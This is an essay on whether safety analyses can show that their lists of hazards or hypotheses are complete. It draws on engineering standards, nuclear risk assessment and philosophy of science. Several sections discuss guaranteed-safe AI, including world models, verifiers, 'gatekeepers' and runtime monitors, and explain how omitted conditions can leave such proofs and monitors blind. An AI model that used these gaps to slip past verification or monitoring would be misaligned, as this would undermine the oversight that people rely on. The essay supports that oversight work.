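# Can a list of hazardous conditions be shown to be complete? Unconceived alternatives and the catch-all hypothesis in safety claims

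## Lists of conditions, and what may be missing from them

A completeness claim is the claim that a list of conditions, hazards or hypotheses omits nothing relevant to the conclusion drawn from it. Engineers make such a claim, usually implicitly, when they call a system safe under stated conditions. Scientists make one when they accept a theory because its known rivals have failed. Either list may lack a relevant entry that nobody involved has thought of, which philosophers of science call an unconceived alternative.

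Take an invented case. A small driverless vehicle delivers parcels in residential streets at up to 18 km/h. Its engineers have listed eight attributes of the conditions it will work in (road type, speed, gradient, rain, light, air temperature, payload, pedestrians), set a permitted range for each, and proved that the vehicle brakes in time for every combination within those ranges. The proof rests on a textbook formula. On level ground a vehicle with speed v, whose brakes take hold after a delay t, stops within the distance

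d = vt + v²/(2μg)

where μ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². The engineers work out the lowest μ from road type, rain and temperature, and it comes to 0.5. At 5 m/s (18 km/h), with a delay of 0.3 seconds, the vehicle then needs about 4.0 metres. Its sensors pick out a person at 6 metres even in the worst permitted light, so it stops with room to spare.

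In October the trees along one street drop their leaves, and rain turns them into a slippery film. All eight attributes are still within range. Friction on the film is 0.2, the vehicle needs 7.9 metres, and it hits whoever is standing at 6. The proof contains no mistake. It is a theorem about streets where road type, rain and temperature fix the friction, and on this street they don't. (Naming the leaves puts them on the list, of course, so any printed example of a ninth attribute is slightly false to the situation of the people who missed it.)

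### The coverage requirement in guaranteed-safe AI

The same gap exists in a more ambitious programme, which seeks proofs for AI systems far less confined than a parcel carrier. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, showing that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. For the delivery vehicle, the world model contains the braking formula and the rule that gives friction from road type, rain and temperature. The specification is that the vehicle never strikes a person, and the verifier is the program that checks the proof across the permitted ranges.

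The guarantee holds only relative to the world model, so the definition includes the condition that the model should cover "all potential future effects" of the system and its environment that are relevant to the specification. Where feasible, the model should also over-approximate these effects, which means allowing for at least everything that can happen and perhaps for more. This is a strong completeness claim. Dalrymple and colleagues soften it by adding that the model need not be a "complete" model of the world, because the right level of detail depends on the specification and the context of use. The colour of the parcels, for example, can be left out. But nobody had considered the leaves, and a person who leaves something out as irrelevant must either have considered it or have a general argument that everything of its kind is irrelevant.

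Over-approximation can supply a general argument of that sort. Suppose the engineers had ignored what they knew about wet asphalt and proved the result for any friction down to 0.2. The theorem would then cover leaves and any other film or grit that leaves friction at 0.2 or better, whether or not anyone had thought of it, but the top speed would be limited to about 15 km/h. The wider margin would still not cover a ninth attribute that acts in another way, for instance by shortening the distance at which the sensors detect a person.

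Dalrymple and colleagues consider the objection that the world may be too complex for any adequate model. They reply that the model can include uncertainty about itself, so that a known chance of model error weakens the guarantee by a known amount. They add that every strategy for safe AI rests on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. That second reply seems right for assumptions people have written down. But people often assume that nothing else matters without writing it down, as the vehicle's engineers did when they stopped their list at eight. The first reply requires someone to estimate the chance of model error, and the hard part is estimating the chance of error from omissions.

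This problem becomes more pressing as proofs become easier to produce. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a programme at ARIA (Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency), Ammann expects trust in the results to depend mainly on the specifications and surrounding assumptions as AI takes over the search for proofs. Since 2024, the programme has stopped counting on timely international agreement that powerful AI should run only behind verified "gatekeepers", and has put more money into tools for formal modelling and verification. Ammann wants those tools, among other things, to help human auditors find hidden assumptions.

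Language models can also write the world models, as Dalrymple and colleagues themselves suggest. Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) tested this with five language models in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*. The researchers had written a reference model for each of nine simple games. Of 135 generated game models, 134 passed a strict audit of whether they ran and were internally consistent, but only 28 matched the reference exactly. On average, the generated models reproduced between 31 and 56 per cent of the reference's structure, depending on the language model. Those percentages somewhat overstate the omissions, because the score also drops when a generated model divides the same situation into different states, and because the main error in the games was structure that the reference did not contain. In open-ended situations, which are closer to a real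 street, only 104 of 135 generated models passed the same audit. Even a pass would not have revealed the missing leaves, because a world model with eight attributes runs perfectly well.

### Operational design domains

Engineers of automated vehicles call their list of conditions an operational design domain. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, uses the definition from the industry standard SAE J3016, which is the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or a feature of one, is specifically designed to function. A note says these conditions include, "but not limited to", restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road characteristics. Standardland's *ODD* gives an example similar to the parcel carrier, a vehicle that drives only within a fixed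 area, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023) sets requirements for a hierarchical taxonomy of operating conditions from which developers can define a domain, which helps them avoid omitting conditions that an earlier committee identified.

A design domain seems modest because it limits what the developer promises. According to guidance from the University of York, the promise is that the vehicle operates safely within the defined conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, by handing control to a human driver or by other means. If the developers cannot demonstrate enough safety within the conditions, they may have to restrict them further, for example by excluding snow.

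A domain restricts only the attributes it names. Here x stands for the eight listed values on a given street at a given moment, and u stands for everything else about that street. The proof shows that the modelled vehicle stops for every x in range, but the promise concerns the real vehicle, which meets x and u together. To get from the proof to the promise, the developers must also assume that while x stays in range, no u the vehicle will actually meet prevents it from stopping. That assumption is the completeness claim, and the promise depends on it whether or not anyone writes it down.

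BSI (2023) defines a separate "target operational domain", the real-world conditions that a vehicle may experience in deployment, and notes that some may lie outside the design domain. Snow would be such a condition for a team that had excluded it. But the leaf-covered street lies inside the design domain as the engineers wrote it, so a monitor that checks the eight attributes would not detect a problem. *Safeguarded AI* describes a broader kind of monitoring, which compares incoming observations with what the mathematical model of the environment allows. This could detect a ninth attribute through its effects, for instance if the wheels slip more than the model allows during gentle braking. But the detection could come too late if the vehicle first brakes hard on leaves in an emergency.

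Nobody in the field seems to think a complete list of situations is available. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) treats listing every conceivable driving situation as impossible, and sets testing the lower target of covering all essential scenarios in the original design. This target is sensible, but claiming to have met it still requires showing that the list of essential scenarios is complete.

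### Duhem's question and the catch-all hypothesis

Philosophers call the reasoning behind the vehicle's safety claim eliminative inference, which means accepting a conclusion after ruling out all the alternatives considered. The engineers considered the ways the vehicle might fail to stop, ruled out each one, and concluded that it will stop.

Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher of the early twentieth century, raised the classic objection to this kind of reasoning in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, where he discusses experiments that were supposed to decide between two theories at one stroke. His main example is light. Newton and his followers took light to consist of very fast projectiles, while Huygens, Young and Fresnel took it to consist of waves in a medium. The projectile theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air, and the wave theory implied that it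 travels more slowly. Léon Foucault found by experiment that it travels more slowly. Duhem thought this result showed that Newton's optics as a whole was wrong, but not which of its assumptions was false. He then supposed, for argument's sake, that the experiment had refuted the projectile hypothesis itself. Even then, he argued, the wave theory would not follow. Of two contradictory theorems in geometry one must be true, but "do two hypotheses in physics ever constitute such a strict dilemma?" James Clerk Maxwell had in the meantime shown that light might equally well be a periodic electrical disturbance, a possibility neither side had considered.

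The philosopher of science Kyle Stanford named this difficulty the problem of unconceived alternatives, and argues from the historical record that scientists have met it repeatedly. His standard for a trustworthy elimination is lower than Duhem's wording might suggest. As Konstantinou (2022) summarises it in a seminar handout, *Kyle Stanford, “The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives”*, people who reason by elimination need reasonable certainty that they have considered all the most likely, plausible or reasonable alternatives, but not every imaginable one. Konstantinou objects that "likely" and "plausible" are vague, and that the argument needs an account of how close a possibility must be before it threatens the conclusion. Engineers are somewhat better placed, since they can replace "plausible" with a target failure rate. An unlisted condition then matters if it is frequent and harmful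 enough to push the failure rate above the target, although engineers cannot look up the frequency of a condition that nobody has thought of.

The philosopher and physicist Abner Shimony proposed accounting for such possibilities with a catch-all hypothesis, which states that every hypothesis on the list is false. Adding it makes any list exhaustive by definition, because either some listed hypothesis is true or none is. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem*, by Samuel Ruhmkorff, presents a probabilistic model of eliminative inference that assigns probabilities to the available theories and to the catch-all.

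Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, describe a food inspector who orders dishes in a restaurant and checks each for salmonella with a test strip. She considers two hypotheses. If the kitchen takes the required precautions, each dish has a 1 per cent chance of infection; if it doesn't, the chance is 20 per cent. She orders five dishes and all five test positive. The probability of that result is 0.2⁵, or 1 in 3,125, if the kitchen is careless, and 0.01⁵, or 1 in 10 billion, if it takes the precautions. With only these two hypotheses on the list, the evidence favours a careless kitchen by a factor of 3.2 million. The inspector instead begins to wonder whether her test strips were contaminated, in which case every dish would test positive whatever the kitchen did. Until then, that hypothesis had been part of the catch-all.

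The huge factor measures only how much better one listed hypothesis does than the other. It does not show whether the list is long enough, though the figure of 1 in 3,125 might have made her suspicious. She could not have learned from the catch-all what to suspect. As Wenmackers and Romeijn point out, it has no content beyond "none of the explicitly formulated hypotheses", so it does not by itself predict how many strips will turn positive. Whether one can sensibly put a number on such a hypothesis is disputed, and Shimony himself advised against it.

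### Underrated conditions and unlisted ones

Suppose the vehicle hits someone in the first rain after a dry month, when dust and oil have made the asphalt unusually slippery. Friction is 0.25 and the stopping distance is 6.6 metres. The accident resembles the one on the leaves, but the fault in the analysis is different, because rain was on the list and the engineers had only underestimated how slippery it could make the road. They can measure friction in the first rain, put the lower value into the model and run the proof again. Before the October accident, no entry in the analysis would have prompted anyone to measure friction on leaves.

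This suggests a rough test. A condition was underrated if somebody could have found the error by asking harder questions about an existing entry, such as how slippery wet asphalt can get, and unlisted if the right question required a new entry. Some cases are borderline. A broad entry like "road type" might have led a diligent engineer to consider leaves on asphalt, and finer entries would have made that more likely.

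A condition that the team considered but dismissed as negligible counts as underrated, since the team gave it a weight of zero. Stanford's problem concerns alternatives that nobody thought of. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, he stresses that earlier scientists had failed to conceive of the theories that later replaced their own, and had not simply ignored or dismissed them. An accident investigator can tell dismissed conditions from unconceived ones only if the engineers recorded what they considered and rejected.

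Shimony dealt separately with underrated hypotheses and missing ones. Under his tempering condition, which he restates in *Vindication*, a seriously proposed hypothesis should start with enough probability to have a chance of acceptance by the end of the inquiry, which guards against underrating it. The catch-all stands for the hypotheses nobody has proposed yet. The vehicle's engineers likewise need two provisions. They can deal with underrating by using wider ranges and more pessimistic values for the eight attributes. For unlisted conditions, they can look for an argument that the list is complete, or set aside a reserve of probability for what it leaves out. This leaves open whether anyone can justify the claim that eight attributes are enough and, if nobody can, how large the reserve should be.

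## Stating what the list is claimed to be complete about

Nobody can judge whether eight attributes are enough without knowing what the engineers claim the list is complete about. People who say "the list is complete" may mean any of four things:

1. Complete by logic: the values given for one attribute leave no gaps.
2. Complete in a vocabulary: the list contains everything relevant that a stated set of terms can express.
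3. Complete as a search: the analysts carried out every step of a stated procedure.
4. Complete about the world: nothing relevant that exists or can happen is missing.

Only a list that is complete about the world can support a promise of safety to the people on the street. The other completeness claims are easier to justify, which is probably why they are so often made instead.

An engineer who divides visibility into under 50 m, 50 to 200 m and over 200 m has covered every distance, because every number is below 50, above 200 or neither. This assumes that a single number describes visibility at a given place and moment, but visibility may differ by direction when the sun is low. The division also covers only visibility. If a person can see for more than 200 m along the October street, the street fits one of the categories, but the leaves are still missing from the list. Adding "other" can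 make the whole list complete by logic alone. If the engineers describe the state of the road as "dry, wet or other", they cover every street, but they then have to prove that the vehicle stops on "other" roads, and they need a friction value for the braking formula.

Harper and Caleb-Solly (2021), in *Towards an Ontological Framework for Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, want to use logic to show that analysts have considered every category of thing a robot might encounter. They study robots that work among people, such as a robot waiter that has to cope with holes in the floor, children and guide dogs as well as customers and tables. Analysts may never manage to list every such thing, so Harper and Caleb-Solly seek classes that do not overlap and together leave nothing out. Their first categories sorted objects by the kind of image they make on the robot's sensors,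 such as point-like or line-like. They concede that they never derived those categories from first principles and so cannot prove them exhaustive, and none of the general classification schemes they reviewed had all the properties they wanted. Even if a scheme were proven exhaustive, analysts could still miss hazards within a class. Wet leaves would presumably belong to some class of ground surfaces, which an analyst could tick off after thinking only about kerbs and potholes.

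With a fixed vocabulary, a computer can do much of the checking. If the engineers split each of the eight attributes into three bands, there are 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations, and a program can work out the braking distance in every one. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) applies a similar idea to test drives: the researchers define features such as light rain or a left turn in a formal logic, then compute which combinations are missing from the recorded drives. The result depends heavily on the terms. As *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) points out, a database that distinguishes only motorway driving from all other driving can reach full coverage straight away. (The paper reserves the word "completeness" for something else, the absence of missing values in the data.)

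Defining scenarios in finer terms helps support a claim of completeness, but only for the aspects of a scenario that those terms describe. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, notes that a team can find every critical case within a scenario defined by parameters and still not have covered the broader scenario from which it took them, because the parameters may not capture all of it. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) makes a similar point about methods that label traffic with predefined tags, which cannot detect a scenario that the tags do not cover.

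An auditor can check a search procedure. The best-known one for hazards is HAZOP, which the chemical company ICI developed in 1963. Analysts combine each property of each part of a system with guide-words such as "no", "more", "reverse" and "as well as", and ask what would follow. Stuphorn, Sieker and Ladkin, in *Dependable Risk Analysis for Systems with E/E/PE Components*, did this for the data network inside a car. They combined 14 terms with 13 guide-words to get 182 possible deviations, of which 59 were meaningful. An auditor can confirm that all 182 have an entry. This partly meets Taylor's requirement, in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, that an analyst know which types of hazard he has found and which remain uninvestigated. For the delivery vehicle, combining "as well as" with "rain" might have made an analyst think of leaves, or equally of hail, and the auditor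 would have found an entry either way.

The October accident shows that these claims, even together, do not establish completeness about the world. The vehicle could still slide into someone even if the permitted ranges have no gaps, the program has checked all 6,561 combinations, and an auditor has confirmed that every guide-word was applied to every attribute. To support a claim about the world, the engineers need evidence about the world. This could be long experience on the streets in question, or a physical argument that covers a whole class of causes, like the proof for any friction down to 0.2, though neither proves that nothing is missing.

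### Ladkin's completeness question

Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at Bielefeld, thinks that engineers can still do much better than they usually do. In *Ontological Analysis* (2005), he asks what he calls the completeness question, "Have you thought of everything?", and how you know if you have. Engineers can sometimes prove the answer, for instance when they ask whether a formal design meets its specification. But they cannot prove that the specification itself is adequate, and Ladkin cites studies that trace most unwelcome incidents with mission-critical systems to inadequate specifications.

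Ladkin's main example is the Radio Link Protocol, a mobile-phone protocol that his group and a laboratory in Montreal set out to verify in the mid-1990s. The common approach was to think of properties the protocol ought to have and prove each one. Ladkin disliked this because it gave no way of knowing whether the list of properties was complete. His group began instead with a description so simple that it was hard to get wrong. It contained a set of items, a sequence of those items, and two operations, which add an item to the end of the sequence and remove the item at the front. This is a first-in, first-out queue, which computer science students learn in their first semester.

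The group then added detail a little at a time, writing a new description at each step, until it reached the protocol's algorithm. At each step it proved that the new description refines the previous one. Roughly, this means that anything the more detailed system can do, the simpler system could also do, ignoring the added detail. Dirk Henkel completed the chain of descriptions and wrote the proofs by hand, in about a hundred pages.

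Because refinement carries over from step to step, the final algorithm behaves like a queue. Like a queue, it cannot swap two messages or deliver one twice, and it also has the queue's other properties, including any that nobody thought to write down. The engineers need to know that a queue is what they want, but they no longer need a complete list of desirable properties.

Whether the first specification is complete therefore remains an open question. It doesn't limit how long a message may wait, so a link that delivered every message in order but an hour late would satisfy it. Ladkin wanted to describe reliable asynchronous transmission, and a queue suits that purpose. If delay matters to the users, someone has to notice the omission, because the later proofs in the chain won't reveal it. A smaller gap remains at the bottom of the chain, where the Montreal team checked the implementation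 against a specification that was only informally equivalent to the last one.

Ladkin applies the same idea to hazards. He starts from a formal ontology, a list of all the objects in a chosen representation of the system, with their properties and relations. This list determines a logical language. The analysts go through the accidents and hazards that the language can express, work out the causes of each, choose countermeasures, and analyse the changed system again. They repeat this at each level of refinement with a richer language. Ladkin points out that somebody still has to list all the expressible hazards, and he uses HAZOP for that.

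If the language is small enough, the analysts can write everything out. Stuphorn and colleagues describe German railway lines without signals, where a dispatcher gives trains permission to enter each section of track. The top-level language has two kinds of object, trains and sections, and three relations: a train is in a section, may occupy it under central responsibility, or may occupy it under local responsibility. The analysts reduced 256 statements to a couple of dozen that differ in meaning, and derived six safety requirements from those. One requirement is that if a train is in a section, no other train may occupy it under central responsibility. The six are complete relative to the language, and the team traced them, with proofs, through further levels down to program code.

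*Objects, Properties, Relations, Assertions*, a later book chapter on the method, warns that this is not possible for every system. The number of possible statements is discouraging, since n yes-or-no facts can form 2 to the power 2ⁿ logically different ones, which is 65,536 for four facts and more than four billion for five.

Even where the enumeration succeeds, completeness also depends on the choice of vocabulary. The railway's top-level language has no term for a tree across the track. The analysts add obstructions and requests for clearance two levels down, where they found new hazards, such as clearance for two trains to enter the same section at once. The chapter's pressure tank example shows the problem at a still more detailed level. The analysts take their first vocabulary from a diagram of the tank, its pipes, its valves and its contents. A badly riveted joint could give way at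 a pressure the tank ought to withstand, but the diagram shows no joints. Since "one cannot infer anything about things one is not given", as the chapter puts it, the first analysis cannot include that accident.

Refinement helps analysts notice missing terms. In the car network, the vocabulary grew from 14 terms to 54 over three versions, which could express 32, 84 and 95 per cent of the deviations the analysis had produced. These percentages do not show progress towards completeness, because they count only deviations that somebody had already identified.

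In the mailing-list discussion *Functional hazard analysis, does it work?*, Ladkin (2016) finds it odd that some engineers call completeness impossible, since hazard analysts devote many of their meetings to whether they have covered everything, and every respectable method includes some test of relative completeness. He advises a team to formulate an objective criterion, show that it has identified every hazard the criterion covers, and then ask what phenomena fall outside the criterion and try to characterise them. Drew Rae, another participant, objected that a team can show completeness against a criterion only if it can build a complete causal model of the system, for the properties of interest, and keep it accurate. Ladkin answered that techniques exist for ensuring completeness "often, sometimes, occasionally", and that his critics had never, to his knowledge, carried out an analysis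 of his kind.

Ladkin and Rae are partly addressing different questions. Ladkin's criterion establishes completeness relative to a vocabulary, while Rae doubts that the vocabulary matches the system. Asking what falls outside the criterion is a sensible response to that doubt, though it cannot settle it. For the delivery vehicle, the criterion might be to cover every way in which road type, rain and temperature affect friction. Engineers who ask what else affects friction have a fair chance of thinking of leaves, but they have no test for when they can stop asking. Ladkin recounts that Daniel Jackson found by formal analysis that a hazard analysis in a book by Nancy Leveson was incomplete. Jan Sanders then tried Ladkin's method on the same example and found features that Jackson had missed. This is evidence for the method, but it gives no reason to think that Sanders found all the missing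 features.

### Completeness uncertainty in nuclear engineering

Nuclear engineers call the doubt that remains completeness uncertainty. They estimate the risk from a reactor by probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which lists accident scenarios, estimates the probability of each and combines them into a total. According to *Uncertainty in External Hazard Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* (Bensi, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2022), Vesely and Rasmuson divided the uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge into three parts in the 1980s. Parameter uncertainty concerns the numbers that go into a model, model uncertainty concerns the choice and accuracy of the model, and completeness uncertainty concerns what the model leaves out.

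The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses the same division. The 2017 revision of its *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs* (2009) defines completeness uncertainty as the uncertainty from contributors to risk that the model does not account for, whether or not analysts know of them. Analysts may know, for example, that a plant has no analysis of earthquakes or of accidents while the reactor is shut down. For known omissions, the NRC accepts a bounding analysis, a deliberately pessimistic calculation which shows that the missing item cannot add much to the risk. Nobody can do this for an unknown contributor, so the NRC relies on other means, such as safety margins.

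The boundary between known and unknown incompleteness is not always clear. The NRC's examples of known incompleteness include failure mechanisms that analysts omit because "their potential existence has not been recognized", which most people would call unknown. Leaving out a system that could help tends to make the calculated risk too high rather than too low. For example, analysts may give no credit for the main feedwater system, which supplies water to the plant.

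A draft report on a 2012 workshop, NRC and EPRI's *Joint Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Electric Power Research Institute Workshop* (2012), describes completeness uncertainty as uncertainty that "cannot be quantified". Yet people use the total from a risk assessment as if it were the whole risk. Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, object that anyone who calculates a total from the model implicitly assumes that the model is complete. The known causes of accidents may be only a small fraction of all causes, especially in new systems. Everett and Dezfuli think analysts can correct for this with a probability, so they evidently disagree that completeness uncertainty cannot be quantified.

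### What "comprehensive" has meant for nuclear waste

Engineers planning to bury nuclear waste may have to consider what could happen to it over a million years, so they cannot find out what they missed by waiting. Tosoni, Salo and Zio (2018), in *Scenario Analysis for the Safety Assessment of Nuclear Waste Repositories*, reviewed 14 safety assessments from Europe, North America and Asia. Finland's regulator had remarked that the scenarios for the planned repository at Olkiluoto might fall short in "comprehensiveness", and the review examines what that word means.

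Assessors usually treat completeness as unattainable, or nearly so, and aim for comprehensiveness instead. They work with two lists. The first contains the factors that shape the repository's future, known as features, events and processes, such as climate, groundwater flow and the state of the canisters. A complete list would have every relevant factor, and a comprehensive one has every factor with a significant influence. The second list contains scenarios, each a possible course of those factors over time. A complete list of scenarios would have every combination of the factors' states. Tosoni and colleagues found no accepted account of what makes a list of scenarios comprehensive, beyond the advice to examine all relevant scenarios.

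In practice, the meaning of comprehensiveness depended on the method. In ten of the 14 assessments, experts proposed a fairly small number of scenarios and argued that these were representative or illustrative. The repository passed if the radiation dose, or another measure of harm, stayed under the legal limit in all of them. The other four assessments put probability distributions on the uncertain factors and sampled large numbers of futures. There, comprehensiveness meant covering the range of futures broadly, with a sample large enough for a reliable estimate. Neither meaning offers much protection against a missing factor, because the scenarios represent only the futures the experts had in mind, and a larger sample just draws more often from the same distributions.

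Tosoni and colleagues propose a definition that does not depend on the method. A set of scenarios is comprehensive if it covers every scenario in which the repository misses one of its performance targets, because without such a failure no harm should follow. Their example is a copper canister under pressure, which meets its target if some thickness of copper remains. A computer model calculates that thickness at six loads, from 5 to 60 megapascals. The analysts run the highest load first and work down. At 40 megapascals some copper is left, and since lower loads do less damage, they can skip the remaining three. The vehicle's engineers use the same kind of reasoning when they check only the lowest friction in a range.

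This is a real improvement on "all relevant scenarios", because it ties relevance to harm. In the terms used above, though, it amounts to completeness in a vocabulary, since it covers the dangerous combinations of factors that are already on the list, and only if the analysts have also identified the right targets. About the list of factors Tosoni and colleagues are not hopeful. Experts draw it up largely in workshops, which tend to favour consensus over diversity, and some significant factors are unlikely to enter it at any stage. They expect little from better methods here and more from accumulated experience. (In 2019 Tosoni and co-authors published a way of putting bounds on the uncertainty that remains.)

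They also warn that whether a scenario is improbable enough to drop can depend on how finely the list divides it. Suppose the vehicle's engineers ignore any condition they expect in less than one operating hour in 10,000. Wet leaves, at one hour in 2,000, would stay on the list. But if a colleague divides them into ten equally common kinds by species of tree, each kind occurs in one hour in 20,000, and the engineers would ignore all ten.

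### Four quantities

People who ask how likely a list is to be incomplete may be asking about any of four quantities. The omission probability is the probability that the list leaves out something relevant. The encounter rate is the probability, per hour of operation, of meeting an unlisted condition. The unlisted risk is the probability of harm through unlisted conditions, per hour or over some other stated period. The catch-all probability is the probability that no hypothesis on a list is true. A reserve of 5 per cent could stand for any of these, so it means little unless the person who set it says which.

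The first three can differ greatly. Suppose there are 200 possible conditions that the vehicle's engineers have not thought of, any of which could stop it from braking in time. Each has an independent 5 per cent chance of being real, meaning that it occurs on the streets the vehicle serves. The probability that at least one is real is 1 − 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 0.99996, so the list is almost certainly incomplete. But suppose also that the vehicle meets each real condition only once in 10 million hours, and that one in a thousand of these encounters injures somebody. On average, ten of the conditions are real, so the vehicle meets one of them once per million hours, and the unlisted conditions cause one injury per billion hours.

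Suppose instead that the engineers have missed at most one condition, again with a 5 per cent chance that they missed one. If they did, the vehicle meets that condition once every 100 hours, and one encounter in 500 causes an injury.

| Quantity | 200 possible omissions, all rare | One possible omission, common if real |
|---|---|---|
| Omission probability | 0.99996 | 0.05 |
| Encounter rate, per hour | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 2,000 |
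| Unlisted risk, per hour | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 million |

The list that is probably complete carries a thousand times the unlisted risk of the list that is almost certainly incomplete. A critic can therefore show that a list must have gaps without showing much about danger, and an engineer who is 95 per cent sure of having found everything may still face a large unlisted risk. When nuclear engineers say that nobody can quantify completeness uncertainty, it would help to know which quantity they mean. Operating data bear most directly on the encounter rate, while the accident record of earlier systems bears most directly on the unlisted risk.

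The omission probability also depends on the conclusion that the list has to support, even when the streets and the list stay the same. If the engineers claim that the vehicle never hits anyone, every rare condition is relevant. If they claim only that unlisted conditions cause fewer than one injury per 100 million hours, more than 100 of the 200 would have to be real for the claim to fail, and the chance of that is negligible.

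The catch-all probability does not belong in the table because it applies to rival hypotheses, of which at most one is true, whereas several road conditions can hold at once. It becomes relevant after the accident, when investigators want to know why the vehicle took 7.9 metres to stop. They might list worn brakes, an overloaded vehicle and a slow controller as possible main causes. They will certainly have left out some possible explanations, but this matters only if the true one is among those omitted. The catch-all probability is the chance that it is, and it should rise towards 1 as they rule out each listed cause.

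This quantity also depends on how strictly one words the hypotheses. No street has exactly the same friction everywhere, so the hypothesis that the braking formula holds exactly is false even on days when the vehicle stops within a few centimetres of the predicted spot. Engineers can avoid this by stating a tolerance, such as 10 per cent, but a tolerance does not account for models that nobody has proposed. Tosoni and colleagues cite advice from Savage not to assign probabilities to alternative models of a repository, mostly because the available models may not include all that could exist, in which case their probabilities might not add up to 1. The catch-all probability is the amount needed to bring the total to 1.

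## What past failures to think of alternatives show

One accident on wet leaves is weak evidence about how often people leave relevant things off their lists. Stanford works from a longer record, the history of science. His argument has four steps:

1. Eliminative inference is reliable only if people considered all the likely alternatives before they ruled out all but one.
2. In the most fundamental areas of science, researchers have repeatedly failed to do so. They accepted a theory without having thought of another that the evidence supported about as well, and that later scientists accepted.
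3. So today's researchers in those areas are probably missing alternatives too.
4. So nobody should believe today's theories in those areas insofar as they rest on elimination.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen had already warned that the best explanation anyone has thought of may be the best of a bad lot. Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation*, notes that van Fraassen argued only that this could happen, whereas Stanford tries to show from history that it does. Stanford's evidence is a list of eight sequences of theories. In one, doctors blamed disease first on imbalanced humours, then bad air, then contagion and finally germs.

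Stanford accepts some arguments by elimination. If one of five guests in a secluded manor is the murderer and the evidence clears four, the fifth did it. He distrusts elimination when it is used to support theories about subjects such as what matter is made of, the remote history of the Earth and the farthest parts of the universe. Konstantinou's example is the conclusion that nothing can travel faster than light.

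The first step matters even more if elimination always works by comparison. *Evidence and Elimination* (2025) presents a Bayesian account of science in which scientists drop a theory when its probability collapses relative to that of a better one. Isolated observations do not refute it. On this account, a theory can survive a good deal of evidence that fits it poorly because nobody has thought of the better one.

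### Darwin, Galton and heredity

Stanford's most detailed case is the nineteenth-century search for the mechanism of heredity. Darwin had no explanation of how inheritance worked when he wrote *On the Origin of Species*, according to the Darwin Correspondence Project. In 1868 he proposed the "provisional hypothesis of Pangenesis", under which every part of the body gives off tiny particles called gemmules. The gemmules collect in the reproductive organs, pass to the offspring and grow into the corresponding parts. A father's nose, on this theory, helps to cause his daughter's nose because it produced the gemmules from which hers grew.

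Darwin's cousin Francis Galton welcomed the theory of pangenesis and tested it on rabbits. If gemmules travelled in the blood, transfusing blood from one breed into another should affect the offspring that the second breed conceived afterwards. The transfusions had no such effect. Pearson (1924), Galton's biographer, concluded from their letters that Darwin had known about the experiments and the assumption behind them.

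Galton then dropped the idea that particles travel through the body. In the 1870s he proposed that the fertilised egg contains a stock of hereditary germs, which he called the stirp. A few germs develop into the body, while the rest stay latent and can pass to the next generation. As evidence, Galton pointed out that people pass on ancestral peculiarities they do not have themselves. On his theory, a father's nose and his daughter's both grow from germs that come down from the same ancestral stock, so his nose does not cause hers.

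Stanford (2006), in *Darwin's Pangenesis and the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, identifies this kind of common cause as the alternative that Darwin missed. Galton's evidence about ancestral peculiarities was hardly new, so Darwin could have used it too. August Weismann proposed a related theory in the 1880s. As Muntean (2022) summarises Stanford's book in *Thinning the Jungle of "Unconceived Alternatives"*, Darwin, Galton and Weismann all overlooked gene regulation, the control of when and where genes act.

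There is some doubt that Darwin failed to think of a common cause. At least one contemporary of Weismann's thought that Darwin had seen the possibility and wanted to exclude it by experiment. If so, Darwin only underrated it.

### What survives a change of theory

Chakravartty (2007), in *What you don't know can't hurt you*, accepts that scientists routinely miss good alternatives and thinks this should surprise nobody, but he denies that it undermines everything in their theories. Thomson, Rutherford and Bohr held very different theories of the electron, but all believed in negative charge, and experimenters could manipulate charged things in highly systematic ways. When Maxwell's theory of light replaced Fresnel's, some of Fresnel's equations for reflected and refracted light survived.

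Stanford answers earlier defences of this kind by arguing that people can identify the sound parts of a theory only in hindsight, by checking which parts later scientists kept. Chakravartty proposes a test that scientists can apply in advance, which is whether they know the causes in enough detail to manipulate them systematically. He adds that the theories of heredity do badly on this test, so a careful believer in science would never have been strongly committed to them. Darwin called his own theory of heredity "provisional", which supports Chakravartty's point.

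Chakravartty's distinction applies accurately to the delivery vehicle but doesn't help much. The braking formula, which the engineers could have identified beforehand as the best-tested part of their analysis, held up after the October accident, but the rule that derived friction from road type, rain and temperature did not. A physicist can keep the equations and give up the ether, but the promise to people on the street depended on both the formula and the rule.

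### How far the record generalises

Chakravartty also calls Stanford's argument a red herring, because any answer to an older argument from history also answers this one. The older argument is that most successful theories of the past turned out to be false, so today's probably will too. Magnus disagrees. One answer to the older argument compares science to natural selection. On this view, if scientists keep discarding bad theories, we should expect past failures, and the surviving theories should be better. But scientists can select only from theories that somebody has thought of, just as natural selection works only on variants that exist. Answering Stanford this way would require evidence that scientists have become better at thinking of alternatives.

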